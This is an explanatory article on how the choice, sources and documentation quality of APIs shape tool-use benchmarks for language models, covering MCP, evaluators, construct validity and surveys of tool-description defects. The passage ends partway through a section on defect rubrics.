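# How the choice and documentation of APIs affect tool-use benchmarks for language models

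## What a tool-use benchmark measures, and where the APIs enter

A tool-use benchmark is a standard test of how well a large language model can operate other software. On its own, such a model produces text. It cannot look up today's weather or cancel a hotel booking without access to other programs. One program requests data or an action from another through an application programming interface, or API. An API or other function becomes a tool when a developer offers it to a model with a name, a description and a list of inputs. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts tools by what they do. Some fetch information, such as the current time, some change things, such as a post on a website, and some only compute, as a calculator does. A tool can do more than one of these, as a search engine does.

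A tool-use benchmark usually reports a percentage that depends on both the model and the APIs. A model can fail because the documentation doesn't specify the date format, or because a weather service was offline during the test. It can also pass because the test API was far simpler than any it would meet in use. Anyone who builds or reads such a benchmark has to work out which of these happened.

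### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris. Before the question arrives, a developer has already written a listing for a weather tool. The one below follows the examples in two developer documents, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current temperature and sky conditions in one city.",
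  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City and country, such as Lima, Peru"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "unit"]
  }
}
```

The part under "inputSchema" is the schema, a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters that gives their types and marks which are required. Here the location is free text, the unit must be one of two words, and the model has to supply both. The name, the description, the schema and any examples or stated limits together make up the tool documentation. The model normally has only this documentation to work from, since it cannot see the code behind the tool. OpenAI suggests that developers check their documentation with an "intern test", in which they consider whether a person could use the function correctly with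 only what the model gets.

The application puts this documentation into the prompt along with the user's question. In OpenAI's systems it goes into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's words. The model then replies with a structured request instead of a sentence, which is known as function calling. Here the request names the tool `get_weather` and gives "Paris, France" as the location and "celsius" as the unit. The model doesn't run the tool itself. The application passes the arguments to the backend (the weather service), which returns data such as a temperature of 25 and the unit C. The application adds this to the conversation and sends everything to the model again, and the model writes that it is 25°C in Paris.

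Longer tasks repeat this loop many times, using one call's output as input to the next. A large catalogue (the set of tools offered to the model at one time) may also need a search step first. *SEAL*, a testbed for API use (Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2024), gives the example of a question about tomorrow's weather in New York City. A search program first narrows the catalogue to three similar-looking weather tools, and the model then chooses among them.

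Many applications now handle this exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems (Anthropic, *What is Model Context Protocol?*). Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program called a server connects to a weather service, a database or a payment system and publishes a list of tools. The agent (a model running in a loop with tools) has a client program that fetches the list and later sends the calls. The protocol's maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

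The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also distinguishes two kinds of error when a call fails. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. A departure date in the past produces a tool execution error, with a message explaining the problem. The MCP specification recommends passing this message to the model so that it can try again. Error messages can therefore give the model information about a tool in addition to its documentation.

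The Model Context Protocol specifies the format of a tool listing but leaves its quality to whoever writes the server. A working draft on the protocol's site makes a tool's description optional, so a listing with only a name and schema would comply. Even in the specification's own examples, the definition of the first weather tool doesn't mention a unit, and the sample reply is in Fahrenheit. A second weather tool returns only the number 22.5. The unit, Celsius, appears only in a separate output schema, so a model that didn't see that schema would have to guess.

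### Tasks, answer keys and evaluators

To turn this exchange into a test, a benchmark builder adds tasks, an answer key, and an evaluator. The answer key holds the calls, final state, or answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The evaluator is the program or model that decides whether an attempt passes. The APIs affect all three parts. Builders often write tasks based on the features described in the documentation, and they take the answer key from the same documentation or from a trial run of the API. Some evaluators also need a working backend.

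The cheapest evaluators compare a call's structure with that of a reference call instead of running it. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method borrowed from compilers. A parser turns the call into an abstract syntax tree, an outline of its parts without the spacing and punctuation. The evaluator then checks the function name, the parameter names, and the types and values of the arguments. The rules can be strict. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), lists must match in order, and if a task needs several calls, one wrong call fails the task. The method is attractive because the same output always gets the same score. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for agents, uses it to avoid the cost and variance of a model judge. The study leaves out the leaderboard's tasks that use live public APIs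 because their responses change over time.

Several different calls may be right. "Paris", "Paris, France" and "Paris, FR" might all work on the real weather service, while the key contains only one of them. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) puts placeholders in the key wherever a value has no single right form or depends on an earlier step, and the evaluator skips those arguments. This keeps some correct calls from being marked wrong, but it also lets wrong values in the skipped arguments pass. Placeholders also don't help a model that reaches the goal by a different sequence of calls, which is Kim and colleagues' main complaint about keys with one fixed path.

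Some structural mistakes are also becoming rare. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema, so missing parameters and wrong types should mostly disappear when a developer turns it on. The model can still choose the wrong tool or the wrong values, and both choices depend heavily on the wording of the documentation.

An executable benchmark runs the calls against a real, simulated or sandboxed backend, so the evaluator can check the results. If the task is to move a passenger to a later flight, the evaluator can compare the final booking database with the expected one, regardless of which calls the model made. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise that the answer key cover every end state that counts as success, and that the evaluator also check records the agent should not have changed. Without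 such care, a benchmark can pass an agent that does nothing. One airline benchmark, τ-bench, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, where the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks and outperformed an agent built on GPT-4o.

Checking the final state doesn't help with a question about the weather in Paris, since looking up a temperature changes nothing, so the evaluator has to examine the answer. It can search the text for "25", but a response that listed every temperature from 0 to 40 would pass that check, and so would "it is not 25 degrees". A second language model acting as judge is more flexible, because it can accept unusual wording and unusual routes to the answer. In the setup of Kim and colleagues, the judge reads the final response and marks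 the request solved, unsolved or unsure, and if unsure it reviews the full record of calls. Judges also make mistakes, which is why Zhu and colleagues want evidence of a judge's accuracy, its consistency with itself and its agreement with people. A judge that reads only the final response may also be unable to distinguish a temperature that came from the weather service from one that the tested model made up.

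The choice of scoring method can change the result considerably. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model in 2024, on requests from an older benchmark called ToolBench, with a pool of 500 APIs. The model's arguments matched the key exactly 44% of the time, while the judge passed 76% of its final responses. On requests from another collection, APIGen, the two figures were much closer, at 79% and 85%. Kim and colleagues consider ToolBench's reference calls outdated and unreliable, so the key probably explains part of the wide gap there. A lenient judge would also produce a gap, and it is unclear from these figures alone how much each contributed.

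### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A personality test cannot measure personality directly, so someone has to argue that the score reflects it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), still a standard account of how construct validity fails, describes two threats. The first is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the ability affects the score, and the second is construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the ability.

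Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. Irrelevant easiness comes from stray clues or familiar material that let people answer correctly without the ability being tested. A tool-use task has irrelevant difficulty if a model fails it because the weather service is down, while the airline tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing have irrelevant easiness. A benchmark of only one-call weather lookups might have neither fault and still underrepresent tool use, because it would never require a model to combine tools, recover from an error or decide that no tool fits.

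Zhu and colleagues set a similar requirement for individual tasks, which they call task validity. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The task must therefore be solvable with the tools and information supplied, and it must not allow shortcuts. They separate this from outcome validity, which requires that a pass from the evaluator means the agent actually succeeded. Of the ten agent benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

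Benchmark builders often give no evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading research conferences and found that 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it describes academic habits better than current industry practice. Its advice still applies directly to tool use. Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon", and that builders test output format separately when a task requires a strict one. A model that picks the right city to look up but misplaces a bracket has a different weakness from one that picks the wrong city.

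### Documentation, functionality and realism

An API can distort a benchmark score through its documentation, its functionality or its realism. Good documentation is complete, clear and accurate. A functional API works and does something useful. A realistic one resembles the APIs that agents use in practice. An API can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, a popular live service may have terrible documentation, while a mock-up written for a benchmark may have flawless documentation and never go down but be unrealistic.

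Poor documentation can lead even a capable model to call a tool badly. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a popular tool that retrieves historical stock prices from Yahoo Finance. Its documentation lists a `period` parameter, with values from one day to the full history, and says the caller may use start and end instead, but it doesn't list start and end as parameters or give a date format. In the paper's scenario, users ask what happened around last March, and a leading model requests several years of prices. When the tool is modified to name `start_date` and `end_date` and specify the format yyyy-mm-dd, the model requests only the dates it needs. The paper presents this as an illustration of a common failure and gives no counts for it. If a benchmark used the original tool and its answer key contained the March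 dates, an evaluator that matches the structure of calls would fail the model for not using parameters that were never properly described. An evaluator that reads only the final answer might pass the same attempt, if the model found the March prices in the data it retrieved.

Even with the corrected documentation and exactly the right call, the backend returns an error if the benchmark has used up its quota with the data provider. The model then truthfully reports that it cannot get the prices. An evaluator that looks for a closing price records a failure, while one that matches structure records a pass and does not detect the outage. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting such interruptions and stopping the evaluation so that they do not affect the score. Faults that raise no error are harder to detect, such as when a service returns an empty table or last year's prices under today's date.

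To avoid these problems, a builder might replace the live service with a mock-up that takes a ticker and a date and always returns one number. The mock-up has perfect documentation and never breaks. But strong and weak models may both score close to 100%, and the benchmark no longer tests whether either could handle the original tool, which limits how far back minute-by-minute prices go and can return far more data than the question needs. If the mock-up invents a price for a Sunday and the answer key includes it, a model that correctly points out that the market was closed even loses the point.

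Improving a benchmark's documentation can also make it less realistic. Hasan and colleagues found at least one documentation defect, meaning missing, ambiguous or false information, in nearly all the MCP tools they examined. Messick faced the same difficulty with heavy reading, which is a flaw in a test of subject knowledge but not in a test for a job that requires reading. Whether the vague date parameter is a flaw likewise depends on what the builder claims to measure. If it is how well models choose functions and arguments from a specification, the vagueness adds irrelevant difficulty and should be removed. If it is whether models can cope with tools as they find them, the vagueness can stay, provided that the task is still solvable, for instance because a rejected call returns a message with the right format. Documentation that is false in a way no call or error message could reveal spoils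 the task in either case.

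## Choosing where the APIs come from

The builder of a tool-use benchmark can collect APIs from a marketplace, have a language model invent them, write them by hand, take them from users, or connect to live MCP servers. Builders who chose very different sources have all described their benchmarks as realistic or authentic. These words refer to at least five properties, and a benchmark can have some without the others.

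In a test of an agent that handles flight bookings, the backend is real if the calls reach software that is also used outside the test. The documentation is real if a developer wrote it for actual callers. State persists if a cancelled booking no longer appears in later searches. The tools belong together if someone would plausibly give all of them to one agent, as an airline might with flight search and refunds. The requests are realistic if customers would want those things and ask for them in similar words.

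### Marketplace APIs

ToolBench, the best-known marketplace benchmark, takes its APIs from RapidAPI, where developers publish APIs for others to call. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, started with 53,190 of them. They tested each one and removed those that didn't work, were consistently slow, or returned junk such as error messages and the source code of web pages. That left 16,464 APIs in 49 categories, such as weather and social media. These APIs belong to 3,451 "tools", which are groups of related APIs, such as all those one hotel service offers.

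The collection includes each API's description, parameters, sample code and an example response. Developers wrote this documentation, and their mistakes remain in it. For example, EntreAPI Faker, a service that generates dummy data for testing software, has an API that returns a random longitude, but the documentation describes its `max` parameter as the maximum value for latitude.

The requests are less authentic, because ChatGPT wrote them. Qin and colleagues gave it the documentation of a few APIs at a time and asked for requests that would use them. They found that few services on RapidAPI are related, so random combinations rarely fit into one natural request. For requests involving several groups of APIs, they therefore drew two to five groups from the same category, or from one of RapidAPI's narrower collections, and took at most three APIs from each. ChatGPT produced nearly 200,000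 requests, a little over half of them involving several groups. It then tried to solve them with real calls, and the 126,486 it solved became training data.

People wouldn't necessarily use two services for the same task just because they share a category. The instructions gave ChatGPT a model request from a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw it a party, and so needs cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston. Another example, written by human experts for the same purpose, asks for cricket articles about the health benefits of sport and for the chemical elements associated with exercise.

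Qin and colleagues chose a marketplace for its coverage. Earlier collections had few or no real APIs, and the team wanted models to learn to use APIs they had never seen. Other researchers still value this coverage. *ToolOmni* (2026), a paper on agents that search for their own tools, treats ToolBench's breadth as a true open-world setting and an ideal test of generalization. *ToolGate* (2026), which adds formal checks to tool calls, credits ToolBench's wide adoption to its large and realistic API space. The argument for coverage is most convincing for tests of search, because thousands of developers working separately will produce overlapping services and odd names that a single team would struggle to make up.

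The case for using real third-party APIs is less convincing for tests of action, because the benchmark's builder doesn't own the services. The builder cannot, for example, set up a customer account with three bookings and restore it after each run. The services also change or break, which Qin and colleagues gave as one reason for not fixing a correct sequence of calls for each test request.

### Documentation written by a model

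It takes less work to start from short descriptions of real APIs and have a model write the rest. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) took 500 APIs at random from public-apis, a GitHub list of more than 1,400 APIs with a short introduction to each. ChatGPT used each API's name, link and introduction to write a longer description, a set of functions with inputs and outputs, and a formal specification. The original APIs did not have to work, because nothing would call them.

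One language model then wrote the requests, one acted as the assistant, and one acted as the backend, reading the specification and the call and composing a plausible response. After filtering, the collection held 3,938 examples for 426 tools. These tools are groups of functions too, with nearly five functions each on average. A person who reviewed 100 examples judged 88% of the requests solvable and 92% of the backend's responses effective, but only 80% of the action sequences and final answers accurate.

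The invented documentation is probably tidier than real documentation. Tang and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid functions that return excessive data, and to make sure that if a function needs an internal ID, the user can look it up with another function. These are good rules for API design, but real developers often ignore them. The Yahoo Finance tool, for example, can return years of unwanted prices.

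Tang and colleagues compared results on simulated tools and real APIs, using 100 test requests for 10 simulated tools and 114 for 11 real APIs. Their 13-billion-parameter model, trained on the simulated examples, succeeded on 70% of the simulated set and 61% of the real one. GPT-3.5, a leading commercial model of the time, scored 75% and 73%. They concluded that training on simulated tools carries over to real ones. It clearly did to a large extent, since the same model without that training scored 12% on the real APIs.

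A benchmark builder also needs scores on simulated tools to predict scores on real ones. Here GPT-3.5's lead over the model trained on simulated tools grew from 5 points on the simulated test to 11 on the real one. The test sets are small and contain different requests, so this could be partly chance. But a simulated test could plausibly overrate a model trained on the same kind of simulation.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *API-Bank*, went further and had ChatGPT invent the APIs as well. They divided the work among five copies of the model. The first proposed subject areas, such as healthcare or fitness, and the second proposed APIs for them, with entries from public-apis as examples. The third wrote a user's request, the fourth made the calls and simulated the results, and the fifth checked the outcome and discarded 35% of it. This produced 1,888 dialogues and 2,138 APIs, at about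 $0.10 per dialogue, compared with $8 when people wrote them. They also used a model because their human annotators could think of only 100 APIs.

Li and colleagues used these invented APIs to train a model. For the test itself they paid engineers.

### Tools built by hand

API-Bank's test set has 73 working APIs, which took senior engineers 98 person-days to write. At that rate, reproducing all of ToolBench would take one engineer nearly 90 years. Having the APIs written for the benchmark let Li and colleagues control the data behind every call. They filled the databases with starting entries and reset them before each evaluation. For search engines and other sources of outside information, they recorded the results once and always returned the same ones.

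People also wrote the 314 test dialogues. The annotators usually started from randomly drawn APIs, much as ChatGPT did for ToolBench. For the harder dialogues, they first had to decide whether the drawn APIs could serve a single need, and could reject the combination if not. Li and colleagues discarded about a fifth of the annotators' 400 dialogues.

Styles, Miller and colleagues built *WorkBench* (2024) around a single office. Its 26 tools read from and write to five local databases, including a calendar with 300 events and an inbox with 500 emails. The researchers decided against real services such as Gmail because they require authentication and change over time. The 690 tasks come from templates, with ten tasks per template. A typical task is to check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting. The evaluator checks the databases at the end of each task.

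Benchmark designers who own their tools can change them when they make a task impossible, which nobody outside Google could do with Gmail. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) describe tasks that asked the agent to assign work to whoever had the fewest tasks. The search tool returned at most five results and no tool listed the staff, so no agent could work out the answer. Styles and Miller raised the search limit to 200.

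A small, orderly office can also become too easy for agents. GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 completed 98% of the revised set in June 2026. Styles and Miller consider such scores an optimistic estimate of how agents would do at work, because a real inbox has thousands of old messages and spam, and a real calendar goes back years.

τ-bench represents customer service. Its first version, from 2024, has an airline and a shop, each with databases, tools and written policies, and a language model plays the customer. Sierra, the company behind it, sells customer-service agents. The second version, which Sierra released in June 2025, added a telecom company. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for such conversations, counts 114 telecom tasks and notes that the customer can call tools there too, as in technical support, where some of the fixes are in the customer's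 hands.

The third version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, followed in March 2026 and added spoken conversations and a bank with 698 internal documents. Some of the bank's tools appear only in those documents, so the agent has to find them there before it can call them. At release, the best model tested, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and about 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. A benchmark with a simulated backend can therefore still be hard. Harbor's packaged version, *sierra-research/tau3-bench*, contains 375 tasks across the four businesses.

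A benchmark built by hand can still contain mistakes. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. But outsiders could find these mistakes and Sierra could correct them, which is much easier when the databases and tools are public and do not change.

ToolSandbox, which Apple researchers published in 2024, is a good example of a benchmark with persistent state. It has 34 tools and 1,032 test scenarios in a phone-like environment. If cellular service is off, the agent cannot send a text message until it turns service back on. The agent has to notice that one tool depends on what another has done, which a collection of separate lookups would not test.

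### User contributions and live servers

Hand-built tools reflect what their builders think people need. To try to avoid this, the second version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from 2024, added functions and requests that users had contributed. After filtering and cleaning, this part has 2,251 entries. It is called "live" because the material came from users, but the evaluator doesn't run the calls. The same person often supplied both the functions and the request, so the tools are ones that somebody wanted to give a model. However, the contributors are mostly developers experimenting with function calling, and their requests may differ from those of an airline's customers.

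Later versions of BFCL moved toward working backends. The third version added multi-turn conversations, backed by simulated systems that the Berkeley team wrote, and the fourth added web search and memory. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) criticizes the third version because its tasks are only loosely related and its users supply complete information, which real users seldom do.

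MCP servers offer a newer supply of tools. A benchmark can connect to the same servers that agents use at work and give the model the same descriptions. Four such benchmarks appeared in 2025, and they differ mostly in breadth and in how their builders obtained the tasks:

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe (Salesforce) | 11 | all those on its servers | 231, in areas such as maps, code repositories and finance |
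| MCP-Bench (Accenture) | 28 | 250 | written by a model from chains of tools that feed one another |
| LiveMCPBench (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | 70 | 527 | 95 everyday tasks |
| MCP-Atlas (Scale AI) | 36 | 220 | 1,000, written by people who avoided naming the tools |

Live servers are useful for benchmarks because they provide tools that agents encounter in practice, with the same documentation defects. The tools on one server also usually come from one developer who meant them to work together. For instance, a code-repository server can create a branch, change a file and open a request to merge the change.

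The choice of servers can still make a benchmark unrepresentative. LiveMCPBench favors servers that need no access keys so that others can run the benchmark easily. This is sensible, but it excludes most services with private accounts, including many of the business systems where a wrong call does the most damage. Live servers also share some of the marketplace's instability, especially when they pass calls on to outside services.

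### Requests people would make

Yu and colleagues started with user requests. They studied a large collection of user logs and built WildToolBench around three habits they found. Users combine several simple jobs in one message, leave out information they gave earlier, and switch without warning between giving tasks, answering questions and chatting.

Yu and colleagues showed samples of the logged messages to a language model, had it draft new requests, and then selected and rewrote the drafts, because using the messages themselves would have exposed private data. The rewriting mattered because the users in the drafts were too well organized. For example, after asking about the weather in Beijing, one user asked, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?", which was edited to "How about Shanghai?" Nine experts spent a month on the collection, which has 256 dialogues with four tasks each.

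WildToolBench takes its tools from the same public list that Tang and colleagues used, with descriptions covering about 1,600 APIs. Five experts corrected parameters and unreasonable combinations of tools. The requests are much more natural than ToolBench's, but the benchmark scores a model's calls by whether they match the annotated ones and doesn't test them against live services.

None of the 57 models that Yu and colleagues tested got more than 15% of the dialogues entirely right, which sounds worse than it is because each dialogue has four tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61% of individual tasks right. If its mistakes fell at random, it would complete all four tasks in a dialogue about 14% of the time (0.61⁴), close to its actual 14.5%. The decline within a dialogue is more informative. The model solved 78% of first tasks and 50% of fourth tasks, and the later tasks are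 the ones that rely on something said earlier.

Even these requests are not a fair sample of what people ask. Yu and colleagues gave each of the four types of task similar weight and included hidden information and changes of direction in every dialogue. This design is good for finding weaknesses, but it gives little idea of how often an agent would fail in ordinary use, when many users ask one clear question and leave. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

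Yu and colleagues have a related complaint about simulated customers like those in τ-bench. A language model playing a customer tends to behave flawlessly, which makes the task easier, and its behavior varies between runs, which makes scores less stable. Fixed dialogues avoid this instability, but they can't adapt when an agent asks an unexpected question.

### What each source makes realistic

The five properties rarely come together:

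| Source | Real backend | Real documentation | Persistent state | Tools that belong together | Requests people would make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Yes | Yes | Outside the builder's control | Same category or collection, often unrelated | Written by a model |
| ToolAlpaca; API-Bank training set | No, a model imitates it | No | No | Usually, within one invented service | Written by a model |
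| API-Bank test set | Coded for the test | Written for the test | Yes | Checked by annotators for the harder dialogues | Written by people to fit the APIs |
| WorkBench | Coded for the test | Written for the test | Yes | Yes, one office | Filled in from templates |
| τ-bench | Coded for the test | Written for the test | Yes | Yes, one business at a time | Spoken or typed by a simulated customer |
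| ToolSandbox | Coded for the test | Written for the test | Yes | Yes, one phone | Typed by a simulated user |
| BFCL, live part | Calls don't run | Yes, after cleaning | No | Usually, as contributed | Mostly, from developers |
| WildToolBench | Calls are compared with a key | Partly, after cleaning | No | Corrected by experts | Closely modelled on user logs |
| Live MCP servers | Yes | Yes | On some servers | Yes within a server, less surely across servers | Depends on who wrote the tasks |

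Wang and colleagues pointed out two of these weaknesses early, in their 2024 survey. They objected that when builders gather APIs from many places, choose some by a rule and have a model write requests for them, the tools may never be used together in practice and the requests may not be natural. They also found that five of the nine API benchmarks they compared (ToolAlpaca, MetaTool, Gorilla, HuggingGPT and TaskBench) did not support running the calls and checking the results. Two of the five are borderline cases. HuggingGPT's tools do run, but its evaluation does not use their output because of the cost of hosting them, and ToolAlpaca includes a small test on real APIs.

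The objection about combinations is more serious for claims about planning than for claims about filling in arguments. A request for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel can still show whether a model fills in arguments correctly, but it is a poor test of planning because the three lookups don't depend on one another and the agent can make them in any order. By contrast, when an airline customer wants to change flights, the agent has to find the booking, check the fare rules and look for seats before it can change anything, and an early mistake causes errors in the later steps.

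Later benchmarks have dealt with the lack of execution more thoroughly than with the odd combinations of tools. WorkBench, ToolSandbox, τ-bench and the MCP benchmarks all run the calls. The first three also avoid combining unrelated tools by staying within one setting, but this limits them to few kinds of API. The MCP benchmarks cover more kinds, but a task that spans several servers can still combine unrelated tools. For example, a chain that passes a map server's output to a finance server may run perfectly and still be something nobody would ask for. WildToolBench has sensible combinations and natural requests, but it doesn't run the calls live.

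The best source therefore depends on what the score is meant to show. Testing whether a model can find and use unfamiliar APIs requires variety, which justifies the extra work of using a marketplace or a broad set of MCP servers. A hand-built sandbox is better for testing whether an agent can change records reliably, since the builder can reset it and check every record afterward. Model-written tools are useful for practice and for trying out an evaluator cheaply, but a score on them needs at least a small comparison with real APIs, like the one Tang and colleagues provided.

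A company that runs its own agents could get close to all five properties by building a benchmark from requests in its logs and a sandboxed copy of its tools. Outsiders would have trouble checking the result, because the company could hardly publish its customers' messages. If it rewrote them for privacy, it would have to show that the new versions are still requests its customers would make.

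## Checking what the documentation says and leaves out

Once a benchmark's builder has chosen the APIs, the next step is to read their documentation, ideally before anyone writes a task, because once models have been tested it is much harder to work out which failures the documentation caused.

### What a model needs to know

Documentation has to explain what a tool is for, but a model often needs more than that to choose between similar tools. A museum might offer one tool that searches for artworks and another that returns the details of a single work, and a developer could describe both as "get artwork information". The search tool's description should tell the model to use the other tool for dimensions or provenance. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, call this the tool's selection scope. They trained a model to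 rewrite tool descriptions and sorted the useful additions into five categories: selection scope, parameter constraints, dependencies between parameters, dependencies between tools, and a description of the output.

Parameter constraints include formats, ranges and allowed values, such as a limit between 1 and 100. They also include what a value should mean. Guo and colleagues give the example of a tool that returns the year in which a scientific work appeared. An agent asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation passes "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. When the description specifies the full title of the work, the agent passes *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and gets the right answer.

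Some parameters only work together, such as latitude and longitude. Others exclude each other. The Yahoo Finance tool, for example, accepts either a period or start and end dates, but not both. A list of required parameters cannot express either rule. Tools can also depend on each other. A tool that returns a player's trophies in the racing game Trackmania needs a player ID, which few users know, so the documentation should name the tool that supplies it.

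Documentation should list the fields a tool returns, their units and anything a caller might expect but won't get. If the tool changes something, the documentation should also describe side effects, for example that creating an invoice emails it to the customer.

Any of this information can be missing, ambiguous or false. An auditor can often spot a missing date format from the text alone. Ambiguity is harder, because people tend to settle on one reading without noticing another. False documentation can look correct, so the auditor will find the mistake only by calling the tool, reading its code or consulting the provider.

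### What human developers complained about

Software developers had these problems long before language models did. *How API Documentation Fails* (Uddin and Robillard, 2015) reports two surveys of software professionals at IBM. In the first, 69 people gave examples of documentation that had or had not helped them, and the researchers sorted 79 of the complaints into ten kinds of problem. Missing information came up 20 times, ambiguity 16, excessive length 12 and incorrect information only four. In the second, 254 people rated the ten problems. They rarely met incorrect documentation but considered it severe when they did. The researchers concluded that incompleteness, ambiguity and incorrectness most needed fixing.

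The surveys show which problems bother developers, but not what share of documentation has them. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Some of the problems matter less for models. For example, developers disliked clicking through many pages to find a fact, whereas a model usually gets the whole text at once. But a developer with bad documentation can ask a colleague or pick another API, which a model in a benchmark usually can't do.

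One study suggests that developers leave most rules restricting API parameters out of the documentation. In *An Empirical Study on API Parameter Rules*, Zhong, Meng and colleagues (2020) automatically extracted such rules from Java libraries and their documentation, then classified them by hand. Of the parameters with a rule, 86.2% had it only in the code, 10.3% only in the documentation and 3.5% in both. Of the 187 parameters with rules in both places, 79 had rules that didn't match.

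Many undocumented rules are probably harmless because callers would follow them anyway. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) is a benchmark of 20 tools with deliberately damaged documentation. While choosing what to damage, Huang tried hiding the rule that a start date and an end date must be given together, but the model still called the tool correctly. Huang then hid only rules that a competent engineer wouldn't guess, and preferred those that produce a believable wrong answer instead of an error when broken.

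These priorities also make sense for an audit. For example, order numbers in τ-bench's shop begin with "#", and the description of the order-lookup tool includes a warning about this. Few callers would guess this format, and Huang found that deleting the warning made the agent far less efficient.

### How often the information is missing

Four teams, including Guo and colleagues, published estimates for AI tools in 2026. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues) studied the documentation in 14 tool-use datasets. Hasan and colleagues scored 856 tools from MCP servers, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues) examined 10,831 MCP servers. The last two papers call documentation defects "smells", a programmers' term for signs of poor quality.

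| Information | Lu and colleagues: datasets that include it | Guo and colleagues: descriptions that include it | Hasan and colleagues: tools with a defect | Wang and colleagues: defects counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 14 of 14 | Not counted | 56.0% | 3,572 confusing |
| When to use the tool | 2 of 14 | 3.3% | 89.3% | 2,972 missing, 1,583 confusing |
| Parameters | 12 of 14 describe them | 9.9% give limits | 84.3% | 1,285 missing, 3,449 with the wrong meaning |
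| Dependencies between parameters | Not counted | 0.3% | Not counted | Not counted |
| Dependencies between tools | Not counted | 0.3% | Not counted | Not counted |
| Output | 5 of 14 describe it | 11.6% | Not counted separately | 3,093 missing |
| Limits and side effects | 2 of 14 give conditions for calling | Not counted | 89.8% lack limitations | 773 lack side effects |
| Examples | 4 of 14 | Not counted | 77.9% | Not counted |

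All four studies found that developers often fail to explain when to use a tool. The three that looked separately at output found that developers also often leave out what the tool returns. Numbers within the same row aren't directly comparable, because the teams counted different things and had different standards.

Lu and colleagues used the simplest method, in which three of them independently listed the kinds of information in the documentation and then settled disagreements by discussion. They identified 17 kinds across 24,955 tools. Only the name and the description of the function appeared in all 14 datasets, while usage guidance and constraints on calling a tool each appeared in two. The datasets include widely used benchmarks such as ToolBench, API-Bank, ToolAlpaca, WorkBench, τ-bench and WildToolBench.

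These counts are probably reliable, since people did the labelling and only had to note whether information was present. But the counts are coarse, because ToolBench, which contributes about two thirds of the tools, counts as one dataset, and so does a collection of 13 tools. The labelling also didn't cover whether the information was correct. For example, the EntreAPI Faker documentation would count as having a parameter description even though it describes a limit on longitude as a limit on latitude.

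Guo and colleagues assessed individual descriptions of ToolBench's media and finance tools, using stricter tests. A description counted as giving the selection scope only if it helped an agent choose between tools, for instance by naming a case in which not to use this one. It counted as describing the output only if it listed the fields or mentioned something the tool doesn't return. In each of the five categories, fewer than 12% of the original descriptions passed. Guo and colleagues don't say whether people or a model classified them.

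Their lowest figures also partly reflect tools that had nothing to document. A tool with a single parameter has no dependencies between parameters, and many tools need nothing from another tool. Even after a model had rewritten the descriptions, only 30% named another tool that had to come first. The 0.3% figure for the original descriptions still looks far too low, but it doesn't mean that 99.7% of tools have this defect.

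### Why a 97% defect rate partly reflects the rubric

Hasan and colleagues reported that 97.1% of the MCP tools had at least one documentation defect. Their rubric has six parts: purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, parameter explanations, examples, and length and completeness. It draws on Anthropic's guidance and on 15 other sources found by an AI research agent, including blog posts, tutorials and Reddit discussions. Three small language models from different companies scored each part from 1 to 5, and a part counted as defective if its average score was below 3.

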